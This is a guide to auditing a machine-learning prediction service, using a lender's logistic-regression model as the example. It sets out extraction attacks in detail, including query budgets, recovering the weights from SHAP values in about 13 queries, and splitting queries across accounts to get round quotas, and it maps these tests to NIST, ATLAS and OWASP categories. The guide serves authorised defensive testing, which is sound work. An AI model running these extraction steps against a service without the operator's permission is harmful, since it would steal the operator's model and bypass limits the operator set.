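A service may not enforce the limits its operator chose. For instance, the batch method may skip the quota, or a software update may change how the server reads a blank field. An audit checks whether the running service does what the operator intended. The operator's staff can follow the procedure below, and so can an outside reviewer with written permission. Zhao and colleagues, who built the GRIEF fuzzer, tested only servers they controlled. They advise others to use an isolated test deployment, with rate limits and logs good enough for debugging and rollback.

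The example throughout is a lender's logistic regression with 20 numeric inputs, such as income, loan amount and years in the current job. The service returns unrounded scores and allows each account 1,000 predictions a day.

### The procedure

1. Record the interface. List every method a client can call, every field with its permitted values, and everything that comes back, including error messages, explanations, token counts and response times. Send each method one valid and one faulty request, because the documentation may be out of date.
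2. Name the assets. The lender wants to protect the model, the records of past applicants, the applications now passing through the service, and the service's availability.
3. Set the pass marks before seeing any results.
4. Test each stage of the serving pipeline.
5. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, the server software, the preprocessing, the hardware or the quotas. A fixed set of requests with known replies lets a program do most of this.

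For the second step, Oksuz and colleagues recommend naming the caller, the person whose data is at stake and the adversary separately. In the lender's case, the website sends the query, the applicant's data is at stake, and a contractor who reads stored reports is a possible attacker.

The tests also need a pass mark for how the service treats honest users, since a service that rejected every query would pass all the attack tests. The lender can replay 1,000 past applications and count how many the service wrongly rejects. If there are none, the true rate of wrongful rejections is probably below 0.3%.

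| Stage | Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Send 1,001 applications in one batch, then split them between two accounts of the same client | The service answers all of them |
| Validation | Leave out combinations of fields, and send wrong shapes and counts | A score, a server error or a library's own error text instead of the documented rejection |
| Preprocessing | Save the client's input and the numbers that reach the model, and compare them | A difference that the operator did not intend |
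| Execution | Send valid requests alone and then together | A changed answer, a long wait for other clients, or a crash |
| Response | Copy the operator's own model with fixed numbers of queries | A copy whose fidelity exceeds the pass mark |
| Logging | Ask a colleague to find the copying attempt in the logs | The colleague can't connect the queries |

With 20 fields there are over a million combinations of missing ones, so the auditor has to choose which to test. Leaving out everything, each single field, each pair, and all fields but one gives 231 combinations. A field can be missing in several ways: absent, null, an empty string, a space or the text "NaN". Testing each combination in all five ways takes 1,155 queries, so the test account needs a higher quota than an ordinary client's. If the lender accepts incomplete applications, the auditor instead compares each reply with the reply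 that the documented substitute values should produce.

To test how the service handles shape and count, the auditor can send 19 or 21 values instead of 20, a list inside a list, a number too large for the server to store, and a batch with no records. After each faulty request, the auditor should send an ordinary application with a known score and keep sending it for a while, because a server can answer several more requests normally before it crashes.

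The preprocessing test catches errors that checks on the raw form can't find. Suppose an applicant types an income of "50,000" and the server's code stops reading at the comma. The form contains a plausible income, but the model receives 50. For an image service, the auditor saves the resized picture and runs the content filter on it as well as on the original. An outside reviewer needs the operator's help with this test, because the interface normally doesn't return the converted input.

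### Copying the lender's own model

For the extraction test, the auditor uses an account with ordinary client rights and measures fidelity on both real and uniformly random applications. For binary models, Tramèr and colleagues used query budgets from 0.5 to 100 times the number of unknowns. The lender's model has 21 unknowns, so suitable budgets are 10, 21, 105, 420, 1,050 and 2,100 queries.

The result should be a plot of fidelity against the number of queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend such a curve because a final figure doesn't show how many queries the copy took. The curve should start at zero queries, since a copy can have high fidelity before the attacker has sent any. If the model labels 90% of real applicants "low risk", a copy that always answers "low risk" has 90% fidelity on real applications. The test should also use enough records to measure fidelity precisely. With only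 300 real applications, a true fidelity of 99% can easily come out as 98% or 100%.

The auditor can estimate roughly how many queries it will take to extract the model. With full scores, 21 suitable queries are enough. With labels only, the line-search attack that Tramèr and colleagues tested took about 50 times as many, which would be roughly 1,050 here. At the limit of 1,000 queries a day, that would take two days, or one day with two accounts. But adaptive retraining matched their models on more than 99% of inputs with only about 20 queries per unknown. That would be 420 queries for the lender's model, which one account can send in a day.

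| What the service returns | Queries needed | Days at 1,000 a day | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded scores | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrounded scores, but only for complete applications | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores rounded to four or five decimals | about 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels only, for a nearly exact copy of the decisions | about 1,050 | 2 | 11 |
| Labels only, for about 99% agreement | about 420 | 1 | 5 |
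| Labels and unrounded SHAP values | about 13 | 1 | 1 |

Rejecting incomplete applications doesn't change the result. Rounding the returned probabilities to four or five decimals shouldn't either, since it had no effect on the softmax models that Tramèr and colleagues copied. Rounding to two decimals weakens the attack, and the auditor has to measure by how much.

Removing the scores makes the biggest difference, but an explanation can undo it. The last row of the table assumes that the service calculates SHAP values from the model's total before converting it to a probability, and treats the inputs as independent. Each field's SHAP value is then its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For two applications that differ in every field:

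weight = (difference between the two SHAP values) / (difference between the two inputs)

Two replies therefore give all 20 weights. About 11 more queries locate a point where the label changes, which gives the constant.

Lowering the quota makes copying the model take more days, but the attacker needs the same number of queries and can shorten the time by using more accounts. If the service passes the lender's test only when no single account can make a 99% copy within 30 days, the quota would have to be below 14 predictions a day, which is too few for a busy broker. The lender then has to either accept that clients can copy the model or return predictions only for real applications.

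Encoding categories on the server wouldn't help much either. If some inputs were categories, such as the loan's purpose, this would stop the line-search attack, but adaptive retraining worked about as well on such services in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. The multiples of 20 and 50 are averages over six models, so the lender's curve may differ. An attacker who doesn't know the model type can save the replies and try several methods on them, and the auditor should do the same.

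### When a changed answer is a fault

The loan model should give an application the same score whatever else the server is doing, apart from tiny rounding differences. A changed answer is harder to interpret with a language model, because the model may choose its words partly at random and small rounding differences can tip a close choice. GRIEF separates these cases from real faults by replaying the requests:

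1. It saves the timed sequence of requests, including cancellations and disconnections. Each request has one label of its own and another for its prompt, so GRIEF can change the timing while keeping the text the same.
2. If a reply looks wrong, GRIEF replays the requests separately from the original run. It turns off random word choice and asks for log-probabilities.
3. If the new text matches the original, GRIEF drops the case. Otherwise it finds the first token that differs.
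4. It checks whether the original token is among the most likely ones in the replay, and how far it is behind the token that the replay chose:

gap = log-probability of the replay's token − log-probability of the original token

Both values come from the replay. If the original token is among the top candidates and the gap is below a set tolerance, GRIEF treats the difference as harmless. Otherwise it reports a fault.

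Suppose the lender's assistant first asked an applicant for "two" payslips, but asks for "three" in the replay. If the replay's log-probabilities are −0.69 for "three" and −0.73 for "two", the model gave them almost equal probabilities. The gap of 0.04 is within a tolerance of 0.5, so the case passes. If the log-probabilities are instead −0.05 and −4.6, the model gave "three" a probability of 95% and "two" only 1%. The gap of 4.55 is far outside the tolerance, so something probably disturbed the first run.

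This rule avoids many false reports, but it misses some faults, because a fault that changes only close choices looks harmless and one that recurs in the replay produces matching text. Confirming a difference also doesn't show what caused it, as the dispute over vLLM's changed answers illustrates.

GRIEF can also monitor how the server reuses its KV cache, which may reveal a fault before any text changes. It reports a cache anomaly only if the anomaly recurs in at least two thirds of the repeat runs, which means 7 out of 10. A random anomaly that appears in a fifth of runs has less than a 0.1% chance of passing this test, but a real fault that appears in half of all runs has only about a 17% chance. An auditor more concerned about missed faults than false reports should also check the rejected cases.

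An auditor without GRIEF can still repeat Zhao and colleagues' comparison by sending the same request alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside the suspected trigger. The auditor should keep the complete replies, because automatic marking can mislead. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model worked out the correct answer, 20, but kept rechecking it until the reply was cut off. The marking program then recorded the last number in the text, 40, as the answer.

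### What current guidance asks for

Published guidance helps an auditor name the attacks and check for gaps, but it rarely provides a pass mark. The most detailed taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gives each type of attack a number, such as NISTAML.031 for model extraction. It lists limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as defences against extraction, but warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both. The guidance is voluntary, and it sets no acceptable level of risk because that depends on the use.

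One passage could mislead an operator because it describes exact extraction as impossible and recovering an equivalent model as computationally prohibitive. This can't apply to every model, since 21 queries are enough for the lender's. An auditor who cites the attack numbers should also look for a corrected edition, because NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has noted an error since June 2025 on a page of the index that lists them.

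OWASP, an open community, publishes security guidance for language-model applications. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends strict validation to keep inputs within "reasonable size limits", and limits on the log-probabilities that clients can see. It leaves the operator to decide what size is reasonable. A testable version for the lender might be: "The service rejects any request above 10 kilobytes or 100 records before it decodes the contents, and the error message comes from the approved list."

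OWASP's *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, the Japanese translation, lists relevant techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They include exfiltration through the prediction interface, denial of service and "cost harvesting". An auditor can use these names to describe an attack in terms that other security teams recognise, but they don't establish how many queries a service should allow.

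OWASP (2026) has since updated its list. The new edition, dated August 3, 2026, maps its risks to the NIST and ATLAS categories. Unbounded consumption has moved from tenth place to sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The higher rank may justify more testing time, but it does not give testers a pass-or-fail requirement. The Agent Control Standard that OWASP (2026) announced alongside the list concerns AI agents, so it has little bearing on a plain loan model.

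The table matches the audit's tests to the closest categories. The ATLAS column includes only techniques that OWASP's 2025 entry cites.

| Test | NIST, 2025 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shapes and counts | Energy-latency attacks, NISTAML.014, if they exhaust the server | Denial of ML Service, AML.T0029 | Unbounded consumption |
| Input before and after preprocessing | Evasion, NISTAML.022, or indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 | None | Prompt injection |
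| Concurrent valid requests | Energy-latency attacks, if other clients have to wait | Denial of ML Service, AML.T0029 | Unbounded consumption or sensitive information disclosure |
| Copying the model | Model extraction, NISTAML.031 | Exfiltration via ML Inference API, AML.T0024 | Unbounded consumption |

Missing fields have no obvious category, although they can make extraction easier. A crash in an image decoder is mostly an ordinary software flaw, and Vassilev and colleagues expect operators to combine their taxonomy with established secure software practices. For a service without a language model, OWASP's *Input threats* is a better starting point than the top-ten list because it covers evasion, model exfiltration and resource exhaustion for AI systems in general.

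### What a passed audit can't show

Passing a test shows that the service withstood a particular attack with a particular budget. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that fuzzing can't prove the absence of bugs, because its results depend on the starting requests, the changes the fuzzer tries and how long it runs. They tested two serving programs, so their results may not carry over to other software or hardware. Vassilev and colleagues consider testing worthwhile because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest harder, but they advise operators of high-stakes systems to consider other protections too.

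Testing each output separately can miss attacks that combine them. The lender's labels might pass a test that allows 400 queries, and a reviewer who looked only at the scores in the SHAP report might find no problem, but an attacker who uses both outputs can recover the model in about 13 queries. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend testing each output alone and then all of them together, and comparing attacks with and without the explanation. These tests cover only the outputs on the auditor's list, so the results no longer apply if the lender later adds a "what could I change?" tool.

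A real attacker may also have better data than the auditor gave the simulated one. A rival lender with thousands of its own loan records can train a rough model before sending any queries, then query the service only about cases where that model's predictions are uncertain. The auditor can allow for this by running the extraction test three times: with no records, with public loan data, and with a sample of the lender's own applications. If the copy exceeds the fidelity limit only in the last case, the lender has to judge whether any attacker holds records that similar, as a rival, former employee or credit broker might.
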